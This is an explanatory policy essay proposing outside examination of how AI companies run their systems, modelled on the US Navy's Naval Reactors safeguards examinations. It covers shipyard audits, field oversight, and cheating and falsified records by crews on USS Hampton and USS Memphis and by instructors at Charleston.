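# Outside examination of how AI labs operate, modelled on Naval Reactors safeguards examinations

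## Testing a model and examining the people who run it

Outside examiners can check an organisation that runs something dangerous by watching its staff work, questioning them, reading their records and seeing how they cope when something goes wrong. The US Navy does this aboard its nuclear-powered ships. AI companies have so far mostly let outsiders test what their models can do. A company that passes these tests can still fail an examination of its staff, and vice versa.

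Naval Reactors is the joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy responsible for every nuclear propulsion plant in the fleet. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, led the small group of officers that started it in 1946. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes him as abrasive and widely despised within the Navy, and says his influence on the programme is still plain four decades after his death. Mosquera (2004), in *Technical Culture & Safety*, a set of the office's own slides, counted 104 reactors and 82 warships and described the office's responsibilities as "cradle to grave". Outsiders are interested in the office because of its safety record. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, an article on the defence-policy site War on the Rocks, puts that record at over 6,200 reactor-years (one reactor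 running for one year) without a radiological incident. We cannot tell from that figure how much the examinations contributed, since the programme also oversees the design of the plants and the training of the operators.

The *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint NASA and Navy study, describes the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination, or safeguards examination, which a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board of four to seven people gave to each ship's engineering department once a year. The board used written tests, records, interviews and drills, in which the crew handled staged emergencies while the examiners watched. The examination emphasizes day-to-day operation and whether the crew follows its written procedures. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, and the commission's advisory committee separately assess the reactor design for each new class. So the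 Navy already separates the question of whether the machine is sound from the question of whether the people running it are, and these are easy to confuse at an AI company.

### What the staff of an AI company handle

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A thief could run it without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its own service. Staff can expose the weights through ordinary mistakes. For example, an engineer in a hurry might copy the file to a storage area that half the company can read, and forget about it.

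A training run is the process in which a company computes a model's weights, and it can last months. In the later stages, many models practise on working computers by writing code, running it and receiving a score. An engineer might mistakenly leave those computers connected to the internet when the plan was to disconnect them.

When a company releases a model, users inside or outside the company get a system that combines the weights with other parts, such as standing instructions, filters and tools the model may use. Staff can test one combination and release another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, calls this problem configuration drift and argues that a small change, such as a looser filter threshold or a newly enabled tool, can materially alter the chance of harm even if the weights stay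 the same.

### Three things an outsider can check

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. This is the most developed form of outside scrutiny in AI. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Many plans for tougher oversight also focus on the technology. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an online essay aimed at the ten to twelve largest developers, proposes regulating the system as the company provides it, including the model and the software and powers that come with it.

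An outsider can also check what the company promises. Most of the leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the precautions they will take. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would have received 54%. The scores rate only written commitments, and a company may be more careful than its framework suggests or may employ people who have never read it.

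Operational conduct is what staff actually do when they run a hazardous system, as distinct from the system's design and the written rules. It is narrower than "safety culture", which includes attitudes and is harder to define. Examiners can find evidence of conduct in access logs, shift notes, and messages requesting and granting exceptions. They can also ask a junior engineer whom she would call about a problem at three in the morning. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff across departments to learn "how decisions are made in practice vs. policy". As of January 2026, however, they knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of an AI company's risk culture or internal processes. They said existing assessments focused on technical systems, often on the model alone.

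In a hypothetical case, an AI company hires a contractor for six months to make its newest model run faster, which requires access to the weights. When his contract ends, the personnel office closes his email account and collects his badge, but nobody tells the team that issued his key to the weight storage. The following week, outside evaluators begin testing the model. They accurately report that it refuses to help with weapons, shows no deception they can detect, and stays below every danger threshold. The company's policy also requires managers to end all access on the day a person leaves. But the contractor's key still works, so he, or anyone who steals his laptop, can copy the model and run it without the safeguards the evaluators saw.

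More model testing would not help, because the fault is not in the model. Nor would a closer reading of the policy. Someone has to ask for the list of live keys, set it beside the list of current staff and look for a name that appears on only one of them. That is perhaps an afternoon's work, and it requires no knowledge of how the model thinks. (It does require that the list of keys be complete, which is a thing an examiner should doubt.)

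A well-drilled crew cannot make up for a badly designed reactor. Similarly, conscientious engineers can follow every rule while running a model that nobody should have trained. An examiner who looked only at their conduct would give them good marks, so examining conduct cannot replace evaluating the model.

### Whether conduct needs its own examination

Few people dispute that conduct matters, but it is harder to decide whether auditors should examine it separately, with its own methods, or as one part of a general audit. Brundage and colleagues lean towards the general audit. They consider the whole company the right unit of analysis, and would have a lead auditor combine evidence on models and systems, computing hardware and governance, with specialists contracted for individual parts.

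Their own account of how audits go wrong is nevertheless the best reason for a separate examination. They describe an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk, because the part did not represent the whole. One variety closely fits the case of the contractor's key. A company may guard its public service well but leave the storage behind it exposed, and once somebody has taken the weights, the public safeguards no longer matter much. By their count, at least two leading AI companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft, although the count doesn't show how far careless staff were to blame. They also warn that auditors can easily examine what is most legible instead of what bears most on risk. Model tests are very legible because they produce scores that can be charted. If the same team has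 to do everything by a release date, it will probably cut the interviews and the key lists. A separate examination with its own staff and schedule would protect them.

The best argument against examining AI companies this way is that nobody has yet written their equivalent of the reactor manual. Naval examiners can judge a crew because the crew has written procedures and the programme's director has set the standard for the examination. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI companies have no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. Without a standard, examiners will tend to check whatever has paperwork, and staff will learn to complete the paperwork. Modern financial auditing has been developing its rules since the 19th century, yet inspectors of American audit firms still complain of box-checking that risks missing systemic problems. AI labs also change their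 methods much faster than ships change their reactors, so a procedure may be obsolete by the next examination.

The lack of a mature science of AI matters more for some tasks than for others. Nobody needs one to know that a contractor's key should be cancelled the day he leaves. Saying what a competent engineer should do when a training run produces an odd reading is much harder, since the best people in the field may not know what the reading means. An examiner could check that somebody noticed the reading, wrote it down and told a person with the authority to stop the run. But most examiners, and perhaps everyone else, would be unable to judge whether the decision that followed was right.

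*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues that the standard can come first, because aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power all lacked a mature safety science at the outset and developed one under the pressure of a standard. In pharmaceuticals, though, the pressure came partly from a disaster. American drug makers came under mandatory pre-market approval only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, as Brundage and colleagues recount.

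Strict discipline seems to slow new technology but does not rule it out. An essay from Oxford University Press (2014) describes nuclear submarine fleets as organisations that must innovate while staying wholly reliable. After losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963, the US Navy managed this by becoming very cautious and letting safety considerations dominate. Companies competing for customers would probably not accept such a slow pace.

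People grow careless when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes, and the naval programme itself worries about this side effect of examination. The *NNBE Progress Report* quotes a warning to staff from the general manager of the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, one of the programme's two design laboratories, that primary responsibility for reactor safety lies with the organisation doing the work and "is not diminished by reviews external to the line organization".

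### Where the idea comes from

A brief search in October 2026 found no proposal to examine AI companies the way the Navy examines its crews, though a longer search might find one. For now, the idea is best understood as a combination of related proposals, most of which either borrow something else from the nuclear field or draw on a different industry.

The War on the Rocks article comes closest in name, since it calls for a naval AI organisation equivalent to Rickover's. However, that organisation would work to get AI into the fleet and would not examine AI companies. Scholars have applied nuclear history to AI much more broadly. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that they draw on this history in four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements,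 and domestic safety regulation, which is where a crew examination belongs.

The word "safeguards" can mislead readers who know it from literature such as *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). That paper works through the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards verify that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. A naval safeguards examination checks whether a warship's crew can run its reactor safely. Diversion is not at issue, because the reactor is already in military use.

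Other proposals start from the companies. RAND, the research organisation, studied seven American security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons on protecting AI labs. It warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes checks inside the company, but Brundage and colleagues think internal auditing alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, another online essay, focuses more on the organisation than on its auditors. It argues that high reliability is a particular kind of culture, worth investing in where a single failure of a complex system could be catastrophic.

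*Frontier AI Auditing* already includes most elements of this kind of examination, such as staff interviews, walkthroughs that trace a piece of work from start to finish and, at the highest of its four levels of assurance, regular unannounced inspections. The Navy's model adds the drill and a board that includes one or two officers who have commanded a ship.

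## How Naval Reactors examines ships, shipyards and laboratories

At first, engineers from Naval Reactors' headquarters in Washington did the questioning of crews themselves. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, a history he wrote for the Department of Energy, writes that they quizzed a crew when its ship was nearly complete and again after a refuelling. Rickover would not let anyone start a new ship's reactor until the crew's answers satisfied him. Theodore Rockwell, who ran the quizzes, also wanted to test the crew of every ship in service every two years. By August 1964, when he resigned, the fleet was clearly becoming too large for headquarters to keep to that schedule.

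Officers of the nuclear fleet were the obvious people to take over, since they had the training and had run reactors at sea. But Rickover was reluctant to trust anyone outside his own office with safety, and as an engineering officer he could not give orders to the officers who commanded ships. He also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology, and that post obliged him to make sure that reactor operators were safe. William Wegner, one of his senior staff, used the commission's mandate to work out a compromise. Fleet officers would sit on an examining board, but Rickover would choose every member and receive a copy of each report. Rickover (1979) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* that the Chief of Naval Operations had established the boards and that he himself reviewed all their results.

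The Navy wanted to examine each ship at least once a year and eventually had five examining boards, three in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific. Rickover counted 127 nuclear-powered ships in service in 1979. If all five boards were working by then, each had about 25 ships to examine a year, or one every two weeks. Anyone examining AI companies would have far fewer places to visit but the same difficulty finding examiners who had done the work themselves.

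### Two or three days aboard

Duncan describes one examination aboard a Polaris submarine, which carried nuclear missiles. Four officers boarded from a tug. The senior member was a captain who had commanded a submarine, and the other three had each served as engineer officer, the head of a ship's engineering department. All four had read the results of the ship's earlier examinations, and one of the junior members had planned this one.

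The examiners spent the first four hours in the wardroom with the ship's officers and senior enlisted men, going through reports, instructions and technical manuals. They asked to see the long-range training plans. They also asked how a fault had first appeared, what someone had done about it, and what the instructions required him to do. At lunch they chatted with the officers about old friends and former postings, and nobody mentioned the examination.

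By 2003 the board was reviewing all the engineering department's records and giving the whole department a written test, according to the *NNBE Progress Report*. The records include the crew's own critiques of small mishaps, many of them too minor to report to headquarters. These critiques are probably some of the most useful records on the ship, because they show an examiner whether the crew notices its own mistakes. If a reactor department has no mishaps on file for a year, the crew has probably stopped recording them, since a year without any would be extremely unusual.

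In Duncan's account, the board went over the list of drills after lunch with the captain, his second-in-command and the engineer officer. The captain remained responsible for the safety of his ship. Any of the three officers could stop a drill that was going badly. The captain could also refuse a drill for a good reason, and he or the board would then suggest another. The examiners would not touch equipment, answer questions or give orders to anyone on watch. These rules let the board stage emergencies on a working reactor while keeping it clear who was in charge of it. The three officers knew which drills were coming, so the drills must have tested the men on watch more than the people who commanded them.

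The drills went on into the night. In one, the reactor suddenly shut down while the submarine was submerged. In others, a component failed or an instrument gave a warning reading, and the crew had to work out the cause and respond quickly. One examiner usually stood in the reactor control area, two watched from other positions, and the fourth moved around. They had synchronised their watches and wrote down the time of every action. Between drills, the senior member crawled through the bottom compartments with a flashlight, looking under the deck plates, while a junior officer from the ship followed and took notes.

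The board then questioned people in private. The junior examiners gave enlisted men practical problems, such as what to do if an instrument showed something odd while the plant was running in a certain condition. The senior member asked two young officers, both qualified to run a watch in the engine room, about the theory behind the plant, including some mathematics. This division makes sense because a sailor has to know the right action immediately, while an officer may face a situation the procedures don't cover.

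Drills were the hardest part to grade. The examiners combined their notes into a chronology of each drill and checked it against the manuals. They thought it unfair to mark a man down for an action that was correct given the order or information he had received, even if it was not the best response to the actual situation. An examiner who disagreed about a grade had to explain his view and either persuade the others or be persuaded, rather than simply give way. Disagreements were usually three against one, but the one might have seen something from where he stood that the others had missed.

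The examiners had to finish the report before they left the ship, even if only in handwriting, and on this occasion they finished well past midnight. The senior member and the captain then met the squadron commander, the captain's superior, and could talk frankly about weak individuals. Afterwards, the board went through the deficiencies with all the ship's nuclear-trained officers, who could respond. Officers from the ship's other crew came to listen, because Polaris submarines had two crews that took turns at sea and theirs would take the ship on its next patrol.

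### Grades and consequences

The board gave an overall mark and graded six areas: operations, administration, radiation control and chemistry, the condition of the equipment, cleanliness and stowage, and the crew's level of knowledge. The grades for operations and level of knowledge depended mainly on how people performed while an examiner watched or questioned them, while the other four depended largely on months of ordinary work.

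Most ships knew their examination date about six months in advance, which gave them plenty of time to rehearse, though a ship with a poor record might get only 48 hours' warning. With long notice, the drills probably show a crew's best performance rather than its usual one. A year of logs and training records is harder to improve quickly, unless the crew falsifies them, as some have.

A few weeks later Rickover received a table showing the ship's previous result, its present result and whether it had improved or, in the Navy's word, "degraded". If the ship was above average in every category, which was rare, he congratulated the captain and warned him not to let things slip. Usually the results were mixed, and the captain had to write Rickover a special letter explaining each failure and committing to specific corrections. Rickover did not accept promises to try harder. If several grades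 were below average, he telephoned, with what Duncan describes as "a torrent of bitter language" about the captain's ability, intelligence and character.

The consequences Duncan describes therefore fell on a person, and they worked because Rickover was on the other end of the telephone. No officer could command a nuclear-powered ship unless Rickover had accepted him into the programme, so Rickover's opinion mattered a great deal to ambitious officers. An outside examiner without such power over careers would need another way to make a bad grade matter.

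Shouting at captains may not encourage crews to admit their mistakes. The *NNBE Progress Report* describes a gentler procedure for mishaps. As soon as somebody identifies a problem, the people involved meet to establish the facts, and the emphasis is "wholly on fact finding, not on assigning blame". For the most significant events, a second meeting is held to find root causes and lasting corrections. An organisation can encourage candour about small errors and still be severe with a ship that keeps making them, but it has to persuade the crew that it will not use their admissions as grounds for that severity.

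### In what sense the board is external

The examining board reports directly to the command authority for the ship and also to Naval Reactors headquarters, whose director sets the board's standards. The board is therefore independent of the ship but part of the Navy, and its members come from the same community of officers as the people they examine.

With two reporting lines, headquarters would still receive a bad report that a squadron commander might be tempted to withhold to keep a ship at sea. Headquarters also observes the work directly. Krahn, drawing on his time as an engineer at Naval Reactors, says in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that its staff took part in safeguards examinations, and that colleagues saw such an assignment as a sign that an engineer had "made it". Besides the board, a ship's squadron, the type commander (the command responsible for ships of that kind) and the local Naval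 Reactors office each oversee the ship separately.

The arrangement protects much less well against mistakes by Naval Reactors itself. The office approves the plant's design and operating procedures, helps select the crew, controls their nuclear training and sets the standard for the examination. A board can find that a crew has departed from a procedure, but it is poorly placed to find that the procedure is wrong because it judges the crew by that procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of new designs cover only part of this gap.

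For an AI company, the equivalent would be between an internal and an outside audit. Experienced people from elsewhere in the industry would examine the company and report both to its directors and to a body it did not control. No single AI company has anything like the Navy's supply of people who have done the same job on another ship.

### Shipyards and laboratories

Crews run the reactors, but other people design, build, refuel and repair them. Contractors operate the programme's two design laboratories, Bettis and Knolls. Naval Reactors also oversees the shipyards that do nuclear work and the sites where new operators train on real reactors. Every two years, about 20 senior people from headquarters evaluate each of these shipyards and training sites, covering training, quality assurance, environmental protection, emergency preparedness and physical security. Checks on the handling of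 radioactivity take place at least once a year.

The site's managers first write an honest self-assessment of where they are falling short of the requirements. The Naval Reactors field office, which is permanently on the site, reviews it and prepares its own view. A headquarters team then arrives, weighs both accounts and inspects the work. If the team finds a problem that is not in the self-assessment, it criticises the site for missing it and looks into how well the managers examine their own activities. Headquarters must formally agree that the site has resolved any major finding, while the site must document what it did about minor ones.

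This gives managers a reason to admit problems, but only if the examiners are good at finding them. Suppose a manager gets one unit of trouble for an admitted problem, and one unit plus a penalty for a concealed problem that the team discovers. If the team discovers half of the concealed problems, the penalty must exceed one unit before managers are better off, on average, admitting them. If it discovers a quarter, the penalty must exceed three units. A weak examiner who relies on self-assessment will therefore mostly read about problems that the site did not mind admitting.

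Naval Reactors also examines how well a site assesses itself. In a radiation control drill, for example, the site assigns its own monitors to record the workers' mistakes. The headquarters team watches the workers too, then reads the monitors' notes to see what the monitors missed. Naval Reactors expects self-assessment to continue all year, so that managers could tell an unannounced visitor what their weaknesses are and what they are doing about them.

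Each team includes the people at headquarters who own the requirement under examination, typically a senior executive and the engineer responsible for that area. The *NNBE Progress Report* contrasts this with the "auditor with a checklist", who may not know the requirement in detail. According to the same report, the examining board uses a checklist aboard ships, so the objection is presumably to the auditor rather than the checklist. The owners know what the requirement is for and can tell a harmless departure from a dangerous one. They also see whether people can follow it. However, owners who wrote a bad requirement may prefer to blame the shipyard for breaking it.

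Duncan describes a shipyard audit around 1980 in which a dozen people came for a week, three of them solely to check radiation control. The yard had a month or two of notice. As far as practicable, the team judged the yard against written instructions rather than an engineer's opinion of good practice. One specialist spent hours studying X-ray films of welds and found a single misfiled exposure. Others carried out what the office called a vertical audit, following one complicated job from the first work order to the end and checking the drawings, tools, materials and signatures at every step.

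Two engineers from Washington watched the yard examine a young man who wanted a better-paid job in radiation control. His examiners told him that a hose had parted on a Sunday morning and spilled slightly radioactive water on the floor of a dry dock. They gave him the instrument readings and the wind direction, and he wrote on a blackboard what he would do to protect people and the environment. Later Rickover asked how the team could tell that the yard had not put forward its best men. Visitors can guard against this by choosing the names themselves from a full list of staff.

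By the middle of the week the team had found that the yard responded slowly to a radiation drill, that the test for crane operators reused old questions, and that many of the best engineers were in offices when the yard needed them beside the ships. It also found that the yard's own quality inspectors were showing draft reports to the groups they had just inspected, which let those groups correct errors but also press for changes to the findings.

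The visitors did not eat or drink with the yard's staff or use first names with them. On Friday Rickover flew in, read the report and questioned the commander and his staff in front of everyone. Even so, he sometimes doubted that the audits did much good. A yard could improve slowly for years and then quickly lose those gains under a less competent commander or a manager who cared more about the balance sheet.

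### Field offices and the power to stop work

Examiners who visit every year or two will miss most of what happens, so field offices keep watch between visits. In 2003, each of the two laboratories had a field office of about 70 people. When staff there recorded a deficiency during a routine inspection, the manager responsible had one week to say how he would correct it. After a formal audit, the field office had to approve the contractor's planned correction and then check that it was done.

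At shipyards and training reactors, field staff also watch the work, usually unannounced and on any of the three daily shifts. Sometimes they just stand and watch for two hours. Most are naval officers who earlier operated reactors as enlisted men, so they know how a tired crew behaves at four in the morning.

People who work on a site for years tend to adopt its point of view. Duncan describes how reasonable the yard's explanations for a delay could sound to a representative who saw the same officials every day. Rickover forbade field staff and their families to socialise with the contractors. Assistants in each field office wrote reports to him about what they had seen, and the head of the office could not read a report until the assistant had signed it. The head could then add comments or cross out a paragraph he thought trivial, but he could not change the wording, and the crossed-out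 text had to stay legible. Rickover was suspicious of reports with nothing in them, because they could mean either that all was well or that the assistant was not looking.

Representatives had to tell a contractor what was wrong but could not tell it how to fix the problem, because a contractor that followed their instructions could blame them for the result.

Field staff can stop an unsafe operation on the spot. If the Naval Reactors representative at a training site orders a reactor to shut down, nobody may restart it until the director of Naval Reactors agrees. Someone from the site has to explain to him what went wrong and why the correction is good enough. Stoppages for less serious problems, such as a worker in danger of falling, do not go to the director. Programme officials said in 2003 that their representatives rarely have to use the power, because sites usually stop the work themselves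 first. If that is right, counting the orders would badly underestimate the power's effect.

Naval Reactors requires an examination before some decisions, such as starting a new ship's reactor for the first time. For that startup, a headquarters team first tests the crew's knowledge, and the director personally gives permission. Before such events, Naval Reactors engineers also trace selected critical components, asking who installed the part, who inspected the work, where those people's training records are, and who witnessed the tests.

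### Small faults and the congressional review

The office hopes to prevent a serious accident by correcting minor faults early. Staff classify problems, in rising order of severity, as deficiencies, near misses or incidents. After an incident, the ship's captain or the head of the facility must report in writing directly to the director. Sites and crews also report unexpected behaviour by equipment or people, and even some administrative and training problems. Other parts of the programme receive the reports so they can avoid the same mistakes.

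In the early 1990s Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), spent 14 months investigating environmental, health and safety practices at Naval Reactors' land-based facilities, with unrestricted access to staff, sites and records. According to the *NNBE Progress Report*, the GAO looked at 919 formal audits that the field offices had carried out at the laboratories over three years. That is about six a week, or roughly three per laboratory if they were evenly divided. The two offices had some 140 people, so this comes to about two audits per person per year. Naval Reactors had carried out another 28 audits at the laboratories over three years, and one laboratory had produced 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a month.

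The auditors noted that nearly all the issues were minor, although their number might suggest major problems. They took the volume as a sign of thoroughness and told a congressional panel that they had found "no significant deficiencies". In 1991 they also read over 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from the programme's nine land-based prototype reactors. Typical entries concerned blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes in procedures.

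The General Accounting Office's review is the most independent evidence available on how Naval Reactors oversees its sites, because the office worked for Congress and had no stake in the programme. However, the account of the review comes from a report that the Navy helped to write, and the review covered laboratories and prototype sites, not the board that examines crews at sea. Large numbers of minor findings could also mean that inspectors under pressure to find something write up whatever is easiest to see. The auditors' own inspection counts against that explanation here, because they looked for serious problems that the field offices had missed and reported none.

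### What the safety record can show

In May 1979 Rickover told Congress that the programme had accumulated over 1,800 reactor-years without an accident involving a naval reactor or a release of radioactivity with a significant effect on the environment. A later figure is over 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident. Both figures cover only nuclear accidents, so they exclude the loss of USS Thresher. The inquiry into that loss did not determine the immediate cause, but Duncan says it revealed a compelling need to improve the work in all the shipyards.

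Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true risk. If an event has not occurred in a large number of independent trials, three divided by the number of trials gives an upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence. If each reactor-year counts as a trial, 6,200 reactor-years without an accident give a limit of about one accident in 2,070 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 104 reactors would have an accident about every 20 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of accidents alone does not prove it.

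It is even harder to say how much credit the examinations deserve, because the Navy has no unexamined ships for comparison. The first naval reactor started up in 1953, more than ten years before the fleet's boards took over from headquarters, and Rickover's clean record includes those years. Headquarters was already quizzing crews then, so the early period shows only that the programme could keep a clean record without the fleet's boards while it was small.

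Selection and training were also unusually strict. Candidates to become officers had three interviews with senior engineers and a fourth with Rickover. Those he accepted spent six months in the classroom and six months on a working reactor before joining a ship, and roughly one in ten failed. Once aboard, they had to qualify again on that ship's plant. Krahn thinks these personnel practices were arguably more important to the programme's success than its better-known attention to detail and standards. He thinks selection was probably the most important of them, because training could not make a badly chosen person suitable.

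The reactors were designed to tolerate mistakes and faults. Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible conditions, where others might have used average ones. They built in spare capacity so that one failed component would not damage the reactor, and made the plant stable enough to get through expected disturbances without immediate action by the crew. They also limited alarms to conditions that needed a response. Naval plants do not routinely run with uncorrected alarms, whereas the civilian plant at Three Mile Island had over 50 alarms active before its 1979 accident. A naval crew could therefore become fairly careless and still not have an accident, so the safety record might have looked much the same even if the examinations had been poor.

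Rickover would probably have rejected trying to separate these causes. He told Congress that every element of the programme depended on all the others, and that picking out one as the key would not work. He warned his captains that men do not stay trained, and that procedures begin to erode as soon as they are issued. On this view, a ship gets a good crew through selection and training, but needs repeated examination to maintain its standard. This is a plausible theory of why the programme worked, but it does not measure what each part contributed.

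The examiners' findings are better evidence. Most ships fell short in at least one category, which shows that the examinations can detect weaknesses that the crews' own training had not removed. It is almost impossible to tell whether the examinations also prevent accidents, because there have been no accidents to compare with the grades. The Navy could instead check whether ships with low grades later reported more minor incidents, but careful crews report more of what goes wrong, so the best ships might appear to have the most incidents.

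### Whether other organisations can copy it

Naval Reactors has been cautious about recommending itself as a model. When its deputy director described the programme's methods in 2003 to a federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites, he warned that the lessons might not transfer to other organisations because of differences in mission, culture, leadership and experience. Rickover had made a similar point with a story about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships were having serious engineering trouble. The admiral asked for and received a copy of one procedure, which Naval Reactors used to identify faulty equipment, but it did not solve his problem.

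Krahn is more optimistic. He argues that the Department of Energy could adapt some of the methods for its other nuclear sites, since the underlying philosophies are similar. But he is thinking of organisations that also run reactors through contractors. He wants the department to begin with its people, because headquarters staff who know less than the contractor will end up depending on the contractor's advice. Examiners at an AI company who could not interpret an odd reading from a training run would likewise end up depending on the company's advice.

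The civilian nuclear industry developed its own examinations after Three Mile Island, so other commercial operators may also be able to use the idea. However, their financial incentives can differ greatly from those of the naval laboratories. The deputy director explained that the contractors who run the laboratories earn a fee fixed in advance, with no bonus for finishing work by a certain date. They therefore have no financial interest in cutting corners and a strong one in keeping the Navy satisfied until the contract comes up for renewal. Shipbuilding contracts reward speed and low cost, so Naval Reactors has to inspect that work knowing that the yard may gain by hurrying. AI companies competing to release their next model have incentives much more like those of the shipyards.

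## Cheating and false records in the nuclear navy

The crew of a nuclear ship writes most of the records that an examining board reads and sets many of the tests recorded in them, so a dishonest crew can mislead examiners before they come aboard. Sailors falsified this kind of evidence on two submarines, USS Hampton and USS Memphis. Instructors at a training reactor in Charleston, South Carolina, did the same for at least seven years.

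### Water tests on USS Hampton

The water that cools a naval reactor must be very pure, because the wrong chemistry can corrode the plant. Sailors also measure its radioactivity to check that the fuel is intact. In October 2007 a preliminary Navy investigation found that sailors on Hampton had skipped this daily analysis for more than a month and filled in the logs to hide it, according to Fox News' *Safety checks on nuclear submarine went undone for 1 month, Navy says*. Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating* summarises the Navy's later report, which found that crew members had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, about ten months before anyone outside the ship noticed.

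A chief petty officer on the staff of Hampton's squadron noticed irregularities in the records during a routine engineering check, according to remarks by Vice Admiral John Donnelly, who commanded the submarine force, quoted in *USS Hampton* (2007), a post on a submariners' blog. The ship's own superiors therefore caught the fraud, rather than the examining board, but an examination was probably involved. A squadron spokeswoman told Fuentes (2007), in *Submarine Hampton under investigation*, that the problems came to light during preparations for the routine examination at the end of a deployment. An unnamed source told the same newspaper, Navy Times, that this was a safeguards examination, according to a report reproduced in a forum thread by u-5075 (2007), *Something is going on with the USS Hampton*.

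If the source was right, the examination helped before it began, by giving somebody outside the ship a reason to read the logs closely. We cannot tell whether the board would have caught the fraud by itself. Ten months can fall entirely between two annual examinations.

The Navy first punished one officer and five enlisted sailors. By March 2008 it had disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, and the squadron commander had dismissed the captain and the engineer officer. Tests of the coolant showed no damage to the reactor core. The Navy kept the submarine in port until it met the required standards, but the known consequences were mostly discipline for individuals rather than changes to procedures. *USS Hampton* argues that the Navy should ask why a whole division had avoided this job, and whether crews could do the checks faster or less often. It considers Naval Reactors very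 unlikely to admit to having handled the matter badly.

Senior officers gave two explanations. Donnelly thought a group of sailors had been "pushing the easy button" to avoid long hours and hard work. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, blamed the captain for setting standards his crew could not meet and berating people in public. Both may be true, since tired sailors who expect to be shouted at are unlikely to report that they have fallen behind.

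The investigation also uncovered cheating on exams. An officer said he and others had falsified scores or received answers in advance. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer officer, says most of the report concerned such exams. He thought some of the criticism unfair, because senior people on a submarine have usually helped to prepare or review the exams they must later retake. Hampton had only 13 officers, so there cannot have been many people who could write a reactor exam their colleagues had not seen.

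### Answer keys on USS Memphis

In November 2010, Navy leaders learned that an answer key to a training exam had been found in the email of a junior officer on the submarine Memphis. *AP Enterprise exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*, a 2011 Associated Press story published by Fox News, draws on the Navy's investigation. Some sailors got the answers by email before a qualification exam, some sat exams with nobody watching, and some asked their officers for the key without trying to hide it. One man recalled advice to "use their time wisely" when an exam paused for a break, which he took as a hint to look up the answers. It is unclear how long the cheating had gone on.

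The captain lost his command on 18 November, according to Military Periscope (2010). The Navy said he had fostered an environment that failed to uphold its standards of integrity, but did not accuse him of taking part. It punished 13 crew members, about a tenth of the total, and only three of them returned to the ship.

The investigators also found that some of the mechanical operators had cheated partly because the exam questions did not match the answers the markers expected, so a sailor who knew his job could still lose marks. After the Navy corrected the exam, five of the eight sailors stopped using the keys. The sample is tiny, and the discovery may have frightened some of them into stopping. Even so, this is the most direct evidence from any of the three cases that a bad test can lead people to cheat.

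The investigation suggested supervising every qualification exam. The Navy let individual commanders decide what to change, which seems a weak response given how openly sailors on Memphis had asked their officers for answers.

The cheating on Memphis may have been unusual only because it was detected. A Naval Reactors spokesman said that one or two cheating cases a year led to somebody losing his qualification, among 16,000 nuclear-trained people who each took several exams a year. That figure leaves out cheating that nobody detected. Three former officers told the Associated Press that Memphis was an extreme example of shortcuts taken on many submarines. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, said cheating on one qualification exam was "almost universal" aboard his submarine, USS Hartford.

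Hartford Business Journal's *Navy probing cheating on CT, other subs* reports that a Memphis crew member made a similar complaint and that the inspector general of the Atlantic submarine force opened an inquiry in August 2011. The force's commander declared the claims unsubstantiated that December. But Brownfield told the Associated Press that no naval investigator had ever contacted him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. An inquiry that did not interview the best-known public witness is poor evidence that cheating was rare. Two months before the Memphis discovery, Admiral Kirkland Donald, the director of Naval Reactors, had written privately to the head of the Navy about Brownfield's allegations: "I wish I could tell you that we solved the problem".

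### The instructors at Charleston

The Charleston site trains sailors on working reactors before they join the fleet. The cheaters there were experienced enlisted instructors seeking to qualify as engineering watch supervisors. Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, reports that somebody illegally copied the master file of tests and answers from a Navy computer before 2007. Instructors called the copy the "Pencil Files" and passed it around by personal email, compact disc and thumb drive.

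The file held the answers to all 600 questions on five tests. Because the site used the tests in a predictable order, the ringleaders could also tell a colleague which one he would get. The questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes. An inspector could have discovered this by comparing two old tests, and would then have seen how easy cheating had become, though not whether anyone was doing it.

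Nobody seems to have made the comparison. If headquarters kept to its schedule of evaluating each training site every two years, its teams visited at least three times while the ring was active. Naval Reactors also had field staff at the site. The executive officer who approved the exams was also unaware of the cheating, though he had been in the job for only a small part of the time it went on.

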